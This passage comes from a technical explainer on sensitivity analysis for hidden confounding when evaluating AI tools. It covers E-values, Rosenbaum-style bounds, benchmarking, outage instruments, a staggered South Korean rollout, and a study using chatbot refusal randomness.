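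One criticism epidemiologists make of the E-value is that it adds no information to the relative risk. A study that adjusted for 50 well-chosen variables and one that adjusted for none will have the same E-value if they report the same relative risk. Defenders reply that the E-value measures only how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the result, and that readers must judge whether such a factor remains after the adjustment. This is a fair reply, but that judgment is the difficult part of the analysis.

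The E-value calculation also assumes an extreme case in which everyone in one group has the hidden factor. Suppose instead that 30% of unconfirmed patients have it, and that it is 1.76 times as common among them as among confirmed patients. It would then have to multiply the risk of death by about 3.5 to explain the adjusted TREWS result. The E-value is therefore a minimum, and a realistic factor usually has to be stronger. Defenders of the E-value consider this caution about any single factor a merit.

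Even if no single unrecorded aspect of a patient's condition reaches a strength of 1.76, two independent factors with a strength of 1.5 each could together explain the adjusted result. Each can produce a ratio of up to 1.125, and if their effects on risk multiply, the combined ratio is up to 1.27. The formula remains valid if the analyst treats everything hidden as one composite factor. The analyst then has to judge whether hidden severity as a whole could have a strength of 1.76, which is much easier to believe than one missing blood test having that strength.

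Researchers have no agreed scale for deciding whether an E-value is large. Xiang and colleagues examined a study of weight loss and back pain that had E-values between 1.32 and 1.92 and called its results moderately robust. They gave the study's details to four AI models and asked how likely it was that hidden confounding explained each association. For the E-value of 1.32, Claude 4.5 Opus answered "highly likely" and the other three answered "possibly". For a relative risk of 0.82 with an E-value of 1.74, close to the TREWS figures, all four answered "possibly". The models had less trouble calculating E-values. Three reproduced all 11 in the test, and DeepSeek V3 was off by at most 0.23.

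Another complaint is that the usual E-value measures only how strong confounding must be to remove the effect entirely, while an organisation may lose interest in a tool long before its effect reaches zero. Dividing a different target relative risk by the observed one solves this problem. If a hospital would not use prompt confirmation for a relative reduction in deaths of less than 5%, R becomes 0.95/0.813, or 1.17, and the E-value falls from 1.76 to 1.61.

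These adjustments address only confounding, not other errors such as the bias that can arise because the TREWS study selected patients partly by the treatment they received after the alert.

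## Judging how much hidden severity is plausible

A breakdown value of 1.31 is reassuring only if hidden severity had little effect on who was exposed. To judge whether that is plausible, analysts often use benchmarking. They take a severity measure that the log does contain, work out how large Γ or Λ would have to be if that measure were missing, and compare the result with the breakdown value. They then consider whether anything still missing from the log could have as strong an effect.

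### Lactate as a benchmark

In the TREWS data, 74.9% of the promptly confirmed patients had raised lactate, compared with 61.3% of the others. The odds of raised lactate were 0.749/0.251 = 2.98 in the confirmed group and 0.613/0.387 = 1.58 in the other group, a ratio of 1.88. An odds ratio is the same whichever variable is treated as the outcome, so patients with raised lactate also had 1.88 times the odds of prompt confirmation. This ratio is on the same scale as Γ, which compares those odds between two patients.

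Λ measures how far the odds of prompt confirmation depart from their average, which was 1.59. By Bayes' rule, the odds were 1.59 × 74.9/61.3 = 1.94 for patients with raised lactate and 1.59 × 25.1/38.7 = 1.03 for those without it. The odds with raised lactate were 1.22 times the average, and the average was 1.54 times the odds without it. Λ is the larger of these two ratios, 1.54, because it has to cover both departures.

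The crude finding has a breakdown value of only 1.31. A hidden factor could therefore overturn that finding with a weaker relationship to confirmation than one routine blood test had, if the factor were also closely enough related to death.

This doesn't show that the finding is wrong. Adams and colleagues adjusted for lactate, so only severity that lactate and the other logged variables fail to capture can bias their estimate. Lactate is also a danger sign that was more common among the confirmed patients, so leaving it out would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one.

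The Λ bounds also assume the worst possible link between hidden severity and death. Suppose a hidden danger sign was present in 38.7% of unconfirmed patients and 25.1% of confirmed ones, the same shares as for patients without raised lactate. Its Λ would be 1.54. To explain the whole crude gap, it would have to multiply the risk of death by 6.3, from about 6% to about 40%. If it only doubled the risk, mortality would be 1.11 times as high in unconfirmed patients as in confirmed ones, compared with the observed 1.31.

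### Why informal benchmarks can mislead

A benchmark taken directly from the log can understate the strength of hidden severity, even when the analyst is right about how it compares with a logged variable. Cinelli and Hazlett show this with simulated data in *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*. The exposure and the outcome are each the sum of a logged variable X, a hidden variable Z and separate random noise, so the exposure has no effect on the outcome. X and Z are independent and equally strong. A regression that adjusts for X gives a false effect of 0.5, which is highly significant with only 100 cases.

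Suppose the analyst correctly believes that Z is no stronger than X. In the data, X explains a third of the variation in the exposure, and about 10% of the variation in the outcome that remains after accounting for the exposure. If the analyst gives Z the same two values, the estimate falls only to 0.31, so there still appears to be an effect. The correct values for Z are a half and a third, which reduce the estimate to zero.

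The discrepancy has two causes. First, X explains a third of all the variation in the exposure, whereas Z explains half of the variation that remains after accounting for X. Second, accounting for the exposure makes X and Z look negatively related. For example, if clinicians confirm alerts quickly when they see either of two danger signs, a confirmed patient without the logged sign probably had the hidden one. The logged sign therefore looks less dangerous among confirmed patients than it is.

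The problem extends beyond linear regression. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) also simulated a hidden variable identical to a measured one and found that informal benchmarking drastically understated one of the paper's sensitivity parameters.

The lactate calculation above avoids the second problem because it doesn't use deaths, but it is still a crude benchmark for a crude estimate. For the adjusted estimate, the analyst would have to refit the model of who gets confirmed without lactate and see how much patients' weights change. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that using the result as a benchmark for Λ assumes the hidden variable would cause the same worst-case error in a single patient's weight. It also cautions that benchmarking can't rule out hidden confounders.

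### Benchmarks based on explained variance

For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett recommend a formal benchmark that corrects both problems. It describes a hidden variable by two shares. R²ₜ is the share of the variation in exposure that it explains after the logged variables, and R²ᵧ is the share of the variation in outcome that it explains after the logged variables and the exposure. The size of the bias is:

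√[ R²ᵧ × R²ₜ/(1 − R²ₜ) ] × (standard deviation of the remaining outcome ÷ standard deviation of the remaining exposure)

"Remaining" means what is left after removing the part that the logged variables predict and, for the outcome, the part that the exposure predicts.

The robustness value is the breakdown value on this scale when the two shares are equal. For the crude TREWS counts it is 5.8%, so a hidden factor that explained 5.8% of the variation in both confirmation and deaths would be just strong enough to bring the estimate to zero. Lactate explains 2.1% of the variation in confirmation, and a hidden factor with the same link to confirmation would have to explain about 17% of the variation in deaths to reduce the estimate to zero. This is the same factor that multiplied the risk of death by 6.3, expressed here as a share of variation.

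*Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) notes that robustness values are of limited use by themselves, because nobody observes the confounder. In the formal method, the analyst chooses a logged variable and sets limits on how much of the variation in exposure and in outcome the hidden variable could explain, each as a multiple of what the logged variable explains. The method then gives the largest possible bias under those limits. In the simulation, setting both multiples to 1 correctly shows that Z could account for the whole effect.

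The analyst has to assume that the hidden variable is unrelated to the logged ones, or consider only the part of it that the logged ones don't predict. S fits the method because it is defined as the part of severity that the logged variables don't predict, but this definition makes the comparison harder to judge. A doctor may know how much a patient's appearance matters, but probably not how much it matters once lactate, blood pressure and age are known.

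Explained variance doesn't show whether hidden severity makes exposure more or less likely, which is a drawback when the severity indicators in the logs conflict. Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, use correlations instead of their squares, so an analyst can specify the direction.

Small percentages can also be misleading when whole wards or sites receive a model together, because a hidden difference between wards explains less of the variation among individual patients than among ward averages. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) shows that the benchmark shrinks by the same factor at patient level, so a small patient-level share is reassuring only if the benchmark is also at patient level.

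### Calibrated sensitivity models

A calibrated model includes the benchmark in the assumption itself. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, assume that hidden confounding is at most k times as large as measured confounding, and find the range of effects for each k. (They call this multiple Γ, but it isn't Rosenbaum's Γ.) They develop three versions:

- The error in the estimated effect is at most k times the largest change from dropping any one logged variable. This is easy to explain, but gives no information about how hidden severity would have to act.
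- The log of Rosenbaum's Γ is at most k times the largest log odds ratio that any one logged variable produces. If that variable were lactate, with its crude odds ratio of 1.88, k = 1 would allow a Γ of 1.88 and k = 2 would allow 1.88², or 3.5. This version depends on the most extreme cases, which are hard to estimate, so McClean and colleagues use a simpler model of who is exposed to approximate them.
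- The average squared difference in potential outcomes between similar exposed and unexposed cases is at most k times the average difference that appears after dropping sets of logged variables. The analyst has to choose the sets.

The conclusion can depend on which logged variables are used as the benchmark for hidden severity. In the TREWS study, dropping all the logged variables moves the estimate from −3.34 to −4.54 percentage points, a change of 1.2. Hidden severity would have to move the estimate 2.8 times as far, by 3.34 points, to eliminate the benefit. But lactate and the organ-failure score differ between the groups in opposite directions, so their effects on the estimate may partly cancel when both are dropped. If dropping the organ-failure score alone moved the estimate by 2.5 points (an invented figure), hidden severity would have to move it only 1.3 times as far as that.

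Dropping one variable at a time can mislead too, because similar variables can carry much of the same information. Removing blood pressure may change little if the log also contains heart rate and lactate. McClean and colleagues therefore suggest dropping related variables together. They also acknowledge that an analyst could choose a weak benchmark to make a result look robust.

The method requires some measured confounding. If the logged variables are almost unrelated to severity, the benchmark is close to zero, and the model rules out nearly all hidden confounding even when k is large. A poor log would then give the most reassuring result. Assuming that k is at most 1 or 2 is credible only if the log contains most of what staff considered when deciding.

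The benchmark is also an estimate, with its own sampling error. McClean and colleagues include this error in their intervals and show that doing so can make a finding look more or less robust, depending on whether the errors in the benchmark and the adjusted effect reinforce or offset each other.

### When severity decides the exposure

No finite Γ or Λ is correct when hidden severity determines whether a case is exposed. This happens when a rule or routing system sends every case of a certain kind to the same place, or when an experienced user never consults the model on certain cases.

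Suppose a hospital's triage rule sends any patient who has collapsed straight to a doctor, without using the AI model, and the log doesn't record the collapse. Among 1,000 patients with identical logged variables, 20 have collapsed, and 12 of these die. The other 980 have a 10% death rate with or without the model, and staff use it for half of them. The log shows 49 deaths among 490 patients with the model (10%) and 61 among 510 without it (12%). The model appears to reduce mortality by 2 percentage points, and the breakdown value is 1.20. But the collapsed patients' odds of exposure are zero, so the true Λ is infinite. At that value, the range widens to the no-assumption bounds.

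Λ can also grow without limit when there is no strict rule. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds* (Huang and Pimentel, 2022) considers a normally distributed hidden factor that affects exposure through a logistic model. Suppose each standard deviation of the hidden factor raises the odds of exposure by only 22%. The most extreme case will typically have odds that differ from the average by a multiple of about 2 in a log of 1,000 cases, and about 2.7 in a log of a million. The larger log therefore needs a higher Λ, even though the hidden factor is equally weak in both.

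Average-case models limit the typical departure instead of the largest one. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that critics consider the worst-case model too pessimistic because a single kind of case can determine its parameter. One alternative, an L2 model, limits an average of squared departures. Another limits an f-divergence, which averages a function of the ratio between two distributions. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) lists the Kullback–Leibler, squared Hellinger and Pearson χ² divergences as examples. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) uses an f-divergence to limit the average effect of confounders on selection.

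In the triage example, an analyst might use the patients without the model to estimate how those with it would have fared otherwise. Collapsed patients make up 3.9% of those without the model and none of those with it, so their correct weight is 0 and everyone else's is 1.04. The average squared departure from a weight of 1 (the Pearson χ² divergence) is 0.041, and its square root is 0.20. The error in the estimated death rate is at most this root times the outcome's standard deviation of 0.32, or 6.6 percentage points. The effect among patients with the model is therefore between −8.5 and +4.6 points. With an infinite Λ, it could be from −90 to +10 points.

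This works only because the collapsed patients need a weight of zero. To estimate the effect among patients without the model, the analyst would need patients with the model to represent the collapsed ones, and there are none. The required weight is infinite, and so is the average squared departure. Huang and Pimentel assume that every case had some chance of being handled with the model and some chance of being handled without it, even given the hidden factors, so their model doesn't cover a rule that collapsed patients are never handled with the model. Average-case models are useful when hidden severity strongly affects a few cases, but they can't make up for a lack of comparison cases.

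The choice between worst-case and average-case models can reverse a conclusion. Huang and Pimentel compared blood mercury in 234 people who ate a lot of fish and 873 who ate less, and estimated that eating a lot of fish raised mercury about fourfold. A hidden factor like education could explain the whole effect in the worst-case model, but no factor like any of the measured ones could do so in their average-case model. The parameter in their model is the share of the variation in the correct weights that the estimated weights miss. It would have to reach 0.57 to make the result non-significant, but a hidden factor like race, the strongest benchmark, gave only 0.19.

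The narrower range depends on an assumption that is harder to check with staff. A nurse can say whether some patients always bypass the model, but few people could say whether hidden severity accounts for 20% of the variation in the correct weights. Because the assumption limits only the average departure, it also allows very large departures in a few cases, which may be the patients a hospital worries about most.

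Finding the rule is often more useful. If the hospital learns that 20 of the patients treated without the model had collapsed, but not which ones, it can consider every possible number of deaths among them. Mortality among the other patients treated without the model was 12.4% if none of the 20 died and 8.4% if all of them did. Provided nothing else is hidden, the model's average effect on mortality across all 1,000 patients is between −2.4 and +1.6 percentage points, whatever effect it would have had on the 20.

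### Placebo outcomes and placebo exposures

Benchmarks show how strong hidden severity might be. Placebo tests can reveal signs of it by estimating a relationship that should be zero if the adjustment has worked.

A placebo outcome is one that severity can affect but the exposure can't. For TREWS, it could be whether the patient needed oxygen the day before the alert, provided the analysis doesn't already adjust for it. If confirmed patients needed oxygen less often than similar unconfirmed patients, the groups differed before anyone answered the alert. This test can detect only the kinds of severity that affect both oxygen use and death.

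A placebo exposure depends on severity in the same way as the real exposure but can't affect the outcome. For example, staff may ask an AI model for advice while a fault prevents it from responding. If cases with failed requests end worse than similar cases without requests, staff were probably asking about harder cases. This comparison won't detect severity that influences whether staff accept advice, because the failed requests gave them none to accept.

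A null result may only mean that the test was too weak. Suppose a placebo outcome occurs in 10% of patients, and the groups are the same size as in the TREWS study. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 1.5 percentage points each way. If hidden severity explained the whole adjusted benefit of 3.34 points, but affected the placebo outcome only half as much as death, the expected difference would be 1.67 points, and the test would miss it about four times in ten.

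Analysts should report the placebo interval and the size of bias it leaves possible. In the German breast-screening study, for example, the interval was wide enough to include a bias of 11.6%. To convert the interval into a limit on bias in the real outcome, analysts also need to assume how strongly severity affects the placebo compared with the real outcome. A positive placebo result can also mislead, because the placebo may have a confounder that the real comparison doesn't share.

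### Severity in notes and prompts

Free text often contains signs of severity that the structured fields lack. A nurse may write that a patient looks grey, or an engineer may tell an AI model that a fault has come back for the third time. Reviewers or a language model can turn such remarks into a severity score. If the score still predicts exposure and outcome after adjustment for the other logged variables, the original analysis did not account for some of the severity.

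Adjusting for an imperfect score removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example of 200 network outages, using the model reduced the share of long outages by 7.5 percentage points, but the raw comparison showed an increase of 21 points. Suppose a score from the engineers' notes correctly classifies 80% of severe outages and 80% of mild ones, and its errors are unrelated to whether the engineers used the model or how long the outage lasted. Adjusting for this score lowers the apparent increase only to 13.5 points, which removes about a quarter of the bias, and the estimate still has the wrong sign.

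Like a model's score, the text must predate the exposure, which rules out notes that a doctor writes after reading an alert. Prompts exist only for cases where someone used the model, so when the exposure is use, they can't supply a severity score for the unexposed cases. They are more helpful for studying acceptance, because every case in the log then has a prompt.

Some methods combine several proxies to recover the effect itself. They typically need one proxy that is related to the outcome only through severity and the exposure, and another that is unaffected by the exposure and related to it only through severity. The proxies must also carry enough information about severity. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the conditions for such methods stringent. Staff usually read the notes before deciding, so a score based on the notes may well fail the requirement for the second proxy. *Relative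 Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) benchmarks such violations by using measured variables to suggest how large they could be.

### Reporting the result

Sensitivity analysis has been uncommon in published research. Freidling and Zhao cite a check of major medical journals from January 2012, in which 36 of 135 articles with statistical analysis included one. Papers more often give a general warning. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, for instance, gives the adjusted TREWS estimate and notes that residual confounding is possible because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. The warning is correct, but a hospital can't tell from it how much confounding it would take to change its decision.

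A useful report starts with the exposure and the population, which should match the decision. Suppose a hospital is considering extra staff so that clinicians promptly confirm every sepsis alert like those in the study. This would change nothing for the 4,220 patients who already had prompt confirmation, so the relevant effect is among the other 2,657. If p₁ and p₀ are the death rates of the confirmed and unconfirmed patients, that effect lies between p₁/Λ − p₀ and Λp₁ − p₀. Suppose also that the hospital considers the staff worth paying for if mortality in this group falls by at least 2 percentage points (an invented threshold).

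| Λ | Effect among unconfirmed patients, in percentage points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | Hire the staff |
| 1.17 | −6.7 to −2.1 | Hire the staff |
| 1.31 | −8.0 to 0 | Run a trial first, as the benefit may be too small |
| 1.54 | −9.7 to +3.4 | Run a trial first, as confirmation may do harm |

The breakdown value for the sign is 1.31, but the decision changes just above 1.17. The report should give both, along with the lactate benchmark of 1.54 and the reasons that benchmark may be too high or too low. These figures are crude and leave out sampling error, so a real report would use adjusted estimates and add confidence intervals.

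It should also list the assumptions that Λ doesn't cover. For TREWS, these include the assumptions that late confirmation and no confirmation can count as one exposure, that selecting patients by their later treatment didn't distort the comparison, and that no hidden rule decided which alerts clinicians confirmed. The hospital should set its 2-point threshold and choose its benchmark before seeing the ranges, because afterwards it could easily pick values that support the decision it already prefers.

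## Using variation that severity does not drive

When plausible hidden severity exceeds the breakdown value, analysts can't determine the sign of the effect from logged comparisons alone. They can then look for something, such as a server failure, that changed the exposure for reasons unrelated to severity. Statisticians call it an instrument if it affects the outcome only through the exposure.

### An outage as an instrument

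Suppose a hospital's AI model sometimes goes down. While it is up, 1,000 patients arrive. Staff use the model on 700 of them, and 100 of those patients die. Of the other 300, 60 die. Another 1,000 patients arrive while the model is down and staff can't use it, and 180 of them die.

While the model is up, mortality is 14.3% among patients on whom staff use it and 20% among the rest, a raw difference of −5.7 percentage points. Staff choose which patients to use it on, so the difference may reflect case severity.

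If outages are unrelated to severity, the patients who arrive during one include about 700 on whom staff would have used the model and 300 on whom they wouldn't. The outage changes nothing for the 300, so about 60 of them die as before. That leaves 120 deaths among the 700, compared with 100 when the model was up. The effect on patients for whom staff use the model is therefore −20/700, or −2.9 points, half the raw difference. The same figure comes from dividing the difference in overall mortality by the difference in use:

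effect on users = (16% − 18%) / (70% − 0%) = −2.9 points

The average effect on all patients is less certain, because the data don't show how the 300 would have fared with the model. If staff had used it on everyone, between 10% and 40% of patients would have died (100 to 400 of the 1,000). If they had used it on nobody, 18% would have died, as the outage shows. The average effect is therefore between −8 and +22 percentage points. Without the outage data, the no-assumption bounds would be −66 to +34 points.

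The new range is 30 points wide, which is the share of patients on whom staff don't use the model even when they can. A hospital deciding whether to make the model compulsory needs to know how it would affect those patients, and it can't learn that from the outage. If the hospital is instead deciding whether to switch the model off, it needs only the difference between 16% and 18%.

Some patients may get the exposure even during an outage, for example if staff can turn to a different model. The division then gives the effect only for patients whose exposure the outage changes. It also requires that an outage never leads staff to use a model on a patient when they otherwise wouldn't. In 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the narrowest bounds on the average effect for this more general case.

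Instruments also need a lot of data. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the effect on users runs from −7.6 to +1.8 points, so data from this outage would not show whether the effect is positive or negative.

### How an instrument can fail

Outages may be related to severity. IT departments often schedule maintenance at night, when arriving patients may be sicker, and systems tend to fail under heavy load, when wards are crowded. Comparing cases from the same hours of the week deals with the night-time scheduling but not the failures under load.

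An outage may affect deaths in other ways. The same failure might delay laboratory results, or staff who know the model is down might watch every patient more closely. Staff may also have lost skill by relying on the model, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of having installed it.

Dividing by the difference in use magnifies these errors. If delayed laboratory results added 1 percentage point to mortality during the outage, the true effect on users would be −1.4 points instead of −2.9. If staff used the model on only 10% of patients, the same delay would shift the estimate by 10 points.

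The data occasionally show that an instrument is invalid. In the example, 60 of the 1,000 patients who arrived while the model was up were cared for without it and died. An outage should change nothing for patients like them, so we would expect at least about 60 deaths per 1,000 patients during the outage. If only 30 of 1,000 had died, at least one of the conditions would almost certainly be false. Many invalid instruments would still pass this check.

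An alert cut-off can serve as an instrument too. If an alert appears at a score of 90, patients who score 89 and 91 are probably about equally ill, but only those who score 91 get an alert. The comparison fails if staff can influence the score, perhaps by repeating a blood-pressure reading, or if something else changes at 90, such as a rule that sends patients to a monitored bed. The comparison also estimates the effect only for patients near the cut-off, so a hospital would learn little from it about whether alerts help its sickest patients.

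### A staggered rollout in South Korea

Hospitals don't choose a model's installation date to suit any one patient, but other things also change over time. Staggering installation across hospitals helps, because those still waiting show the underlying trend. Suppose mortality falls from 1.4% to 1.1% at a hospital that installs the model, and from 1.3% to 1.1% at one that is still waiting. If both would have followed the same trend without the model, it accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3-point fall.

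*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a staggered rollout of DeepCARS at three South Korean hospitals that had no rapid-response team. VUNO's DeepCARS uses four vital signs to estimate the risk that a ward patient will have a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The researchers analysed 164,761 of the 166,468 admissions they identified between January 2022 and June 2025. In-hospital mortality was 1.26% before DeepCARS and 1.05% after. It was 15% lower with DeepCARS (95% interval 10% to 21%) after adjustment for age, chronic illness, severity at admission, season and several other variables. Cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower (4% to 35%).

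The main analysis doesn't use the staggered dates to remove time trends. Hospitals with and without DeepCARS overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so Kim and colleagues left calendar year out of the model. Any other improvement over those three and a half years therefore counts in favour of DeepCARS, unless the logged variables account for it.

Conditions changed between the periods before and after DeepCARS was introduced. The earlier period includes South Korea's largest wave of COVID-19, in early 2022. In 2024, trainee doctors walked out of the country's teaching hospitals, and this may have changed which patients went to smaller hospitals. That disruption overlapped almost entirely with the DeepCARS period at one of the three hospitals, which supplied 44% of all admissions with the system. Kim and colleagues argue that a single national event is unlikely to explain better outcomes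 at three hospitals with different starting dates. This is reasonable, but a gradual improvement in care could explain those outcomes.

The counts also give some reason for doubt. DeepCARS predicts cardiac arrests on the wards, but if the adjusted figures are right, it prevented only about 29 of those and about 173 deaths. Earlier treatment could have saved patients who would otherwise have died in intensive care, or without an attempt at resuscitation. But the same pattern would appear if mortality was falling for other reasons. The share of admissions with an alert also fell, from 1.9%, based on scores that the researchers calculated afterwards, to 1.3%. Responses to alerts can't have caused this fall, because they come after a patient's first alert. Staff may have acted on scores too low to trigger an alert, which they could also see, but the mix of patients or the recording of vital signs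 may also have changed.

In a further analysis, Kim and colleagues matched patients from the same hospital and calendar year. Mortality was 29% lower with DeepCARS, which gives an E-value of 2.17, whereas the main estimate of 15% would give only 1.63. Such matches are possible only in the year a hospital introduced the system, so the analysis compares earlier months with later ones and can't fully separate the effect of DeepCARS from that of the seasons.

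The E-value also overstates how well the results withstand time trends, because it assumes a limited link between the hidden factor and exposure, while at each hospital the date completely determines exposure. A time trend that made the risk of death 18% higher in the earlier period would be enough to explain the main result, and one that made it 41% higher would explain the matched result. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, and the paper calls for randomised trials.

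### Refusals as a natural experiment

When the exposure is a model's output, random variation may come from the model's own sampling. Chatbots usually sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. These provide comparison cases that a log with complete inputs would otherwise lack.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness to estimate how refusals affect users. The exposure is a refusal in the model's first reply, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message, so a negative effect here is a loss. The hidden factor is the user's intent rather than severity. People with dubious requests may get more refusals and also leave sooner regardless of the reply.

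The data come from the public chat logs LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, restricted to prompts with at least a slight risk score from a moderation tool. Kireyev converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, then matches refused prompts with answered ones that have a similar embedding and risk score. One request, for a story in which a character from *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once.

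A cruder version, which matches on the risk score alone, paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about the facial nerve. The main estimates come from another method, which uses all the conversations. It combines a prediction of who will continue with weights based on each prompt's estimated chance of refusal, and gives the average effect on conversations that the model refused.

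Thirteen of the 19 combinations of model and data set had enough data for a fairly precise estimate. For six of these, Kireyev also gives the sensitivity value of Γ for a matched comparison.

| Model | Data | Effect on continuing, in percentage points (95% interval) | Γ | Matched estimate behind Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b, base model | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | | |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | | |
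| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 4.22 | −32.8, score only |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | 3.13 | −16.0, score only |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 3.21 | −8.0, text and score |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 4.94 | −13.1, score only |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | | |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | | |
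| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 6.34 | −30.6, text and score |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 3.31 | −11.9, text and score |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | | |

In seven of the 13 combinations, refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the interval includes zero. Adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, it changed the gap from −21 points to −3.

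Kireyev names two ways a hidden factor could re-enter the comparison. The model may respond to a feature of a prompt's style that the embedding doesn't capture and that also predicts whether the user continues. Or a prompt may contain a jailbreak marker (wording designed to get around the model's safeguards) that affects the model's response but that the embedding doesn't capture. Both are possible because the matched prompts are usually similar rather than identical.

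The large values of Γ offer less protection against this than they seem to. Three of the six come from matching on the risk score alone. For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, that matching gives an effect of −13.1 points and a Γ of 4.94, but the effect almost disappears once the analysis accounts for the text of the prompts. Factors missing from the score-only comparison were therefore enough to account for nearly all of an effect with a Γ of almost 5. The matched estimate is close to the headline estimate only for GPT-4o on general traffic and the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo.

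Sampling also accounts for only part of the variation in refusals. Given one refused and one answered conversation from the WildChat data, the embedding and risk score alone are enough to identify the refused one about nine times in ten, so most of the difference between the two groups comes from the prompts. The cleanest test uses only pairs of prompts that match nearly word for word. Its estimate is −11.7 points for the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, close to the headline estimate, and −3.3 points for the January 2024 version, with an interval that includes zero.

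Whether a user continues the conversation also needs careful interpretation as an outcome. After refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo, 41% of follow-up messages were empty, which prompted the model to try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the request. These users are unlikely to have continued because they were satisfied. Other users pasted the refused prompt into a new conversation, which counts as leaving the first one even though they stayed on the service.

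An organisation with its own model could improve on this design by running each logged prompt through the model many times and counting the refusals. Conversations with the same measured chance of refusal are comparable even if the users' intentions differ, because only random sampling determines which of them the model refuses. The reruns require the complete input, the original settings and the same model version. Prompts that the model always or never refuses still provide no comparison.

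### A small experiment plus replay

Replay can also help an organisation choose between models. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment and a replay of each model on stored inputs together identify how well each model would do if everyone used it. The experiment shows how good each kind of output is, and replay shows how often each model produces it:

value of model a in context x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a gives when replayed on x

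Here r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment among cases with context x and output m. Suppose a company randomly assigns each user one of two support assistants. When users report a fault, it lasts more than a day in 25% of cases after a detailed answer and 40% after a brief one. In replay, model A gives a detailed answer 40% of the time and model B 80%. Under A, 34% of faults would last more than a day (0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 40%), and under B, 28%. A might still look better in the company's ordinary logs if expert users prefer it and fix most faults themselves.

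The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay produces outputs with the same probabilities as live use, and only outputs that could have occurred in the experiment for the same context.
- The logs and the experiment measure the same outcome, and the same context, output and hidden user state lead to the same distribution of outcomes in both.
- Once the context and model are fixed, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the output.
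- The model affects the outcome only through its output, which would be false if one model answered too slowly to be useful.
- The contexts in the experiment are representative of those the organisation cares about.

The fourth assumption restricts the theorem to a single turn. In a longer conversation, replay can regenerate the model's answers, but not what the user would have written in response to a different answer.

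Comparing the randomised groups directly would identify the average value of each model in the experiment, with fewer assumptions than replay. Replay is more precise, because it uses every outcome in the experiment to help estimate how good a given output is, whichever model produced it.

The confounded logs do not help identify the effect and can only reduce estimation error. For example, an analyst can train a model on millions of logged cases to predict how good an output is, then use the experiment to correct its predictions. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the two sources, on partly simulated data and on stored outputs for summarisation and coding, and found that none was best in every case. Estimates from the experiment alone avoid confounding but are noisy when the experiment is small, whereas estimates from the logs alone are precise but biased.

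### From a trial to an updated model

Organisations update models more often than they can run trials. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how to bound the effect of a new version using a trial of an old one. The analyst runs the new version on the inputs from the trial and looks for cases where its output matches that of a version in the trial.

The same alert may still have a different effect if it comes from a model that people trust more. Chen and Oberst therefore assume that, for a given output, a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that staff who see no alert act as if there were no model, and that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. Where no version in the trial gave the new output, the outcome could be anywhere between that minimum and maximum.

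Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients compares using no model with using a model that alerts staff to the 100 patients with the highest scores. A new version is equally accurate overall but also alerts staff to the next 100. In the trial, mortality was 20% among the top 100 with an alert, 10% among the next 100 without one, and 2% among the other 800, so the old version would have 46 deaths. With the new version, 20 of the top 100 and 16 of the other 800 would die, but the trial did not show how many of the next 100 would die if staff received alerts about them. Total deaths could be anywhere from 36 to 136.

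*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows this range by using the true diagnosis and assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Suppose 50 of the middle group had the disease, and that without alerts 8 of them and 2 of the other 50 died. Alerts would be correct for the first 50, so at most 8 of them would die, and wrong for the other 50, so at least 2 of them would die. The middle group would then have between 2 and 58 deaths, and the total would be between 38 and 94, so the new version could still be better or worse than the old one.

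Zhang and colleagues also let trust depend on how accurate a model is for each kind of case, and assume that greater trust makes wrong predictions more harmful. They tested the method in simulations based on a real experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher if the defendant appears in court and slightly lower if the judge requires bail.

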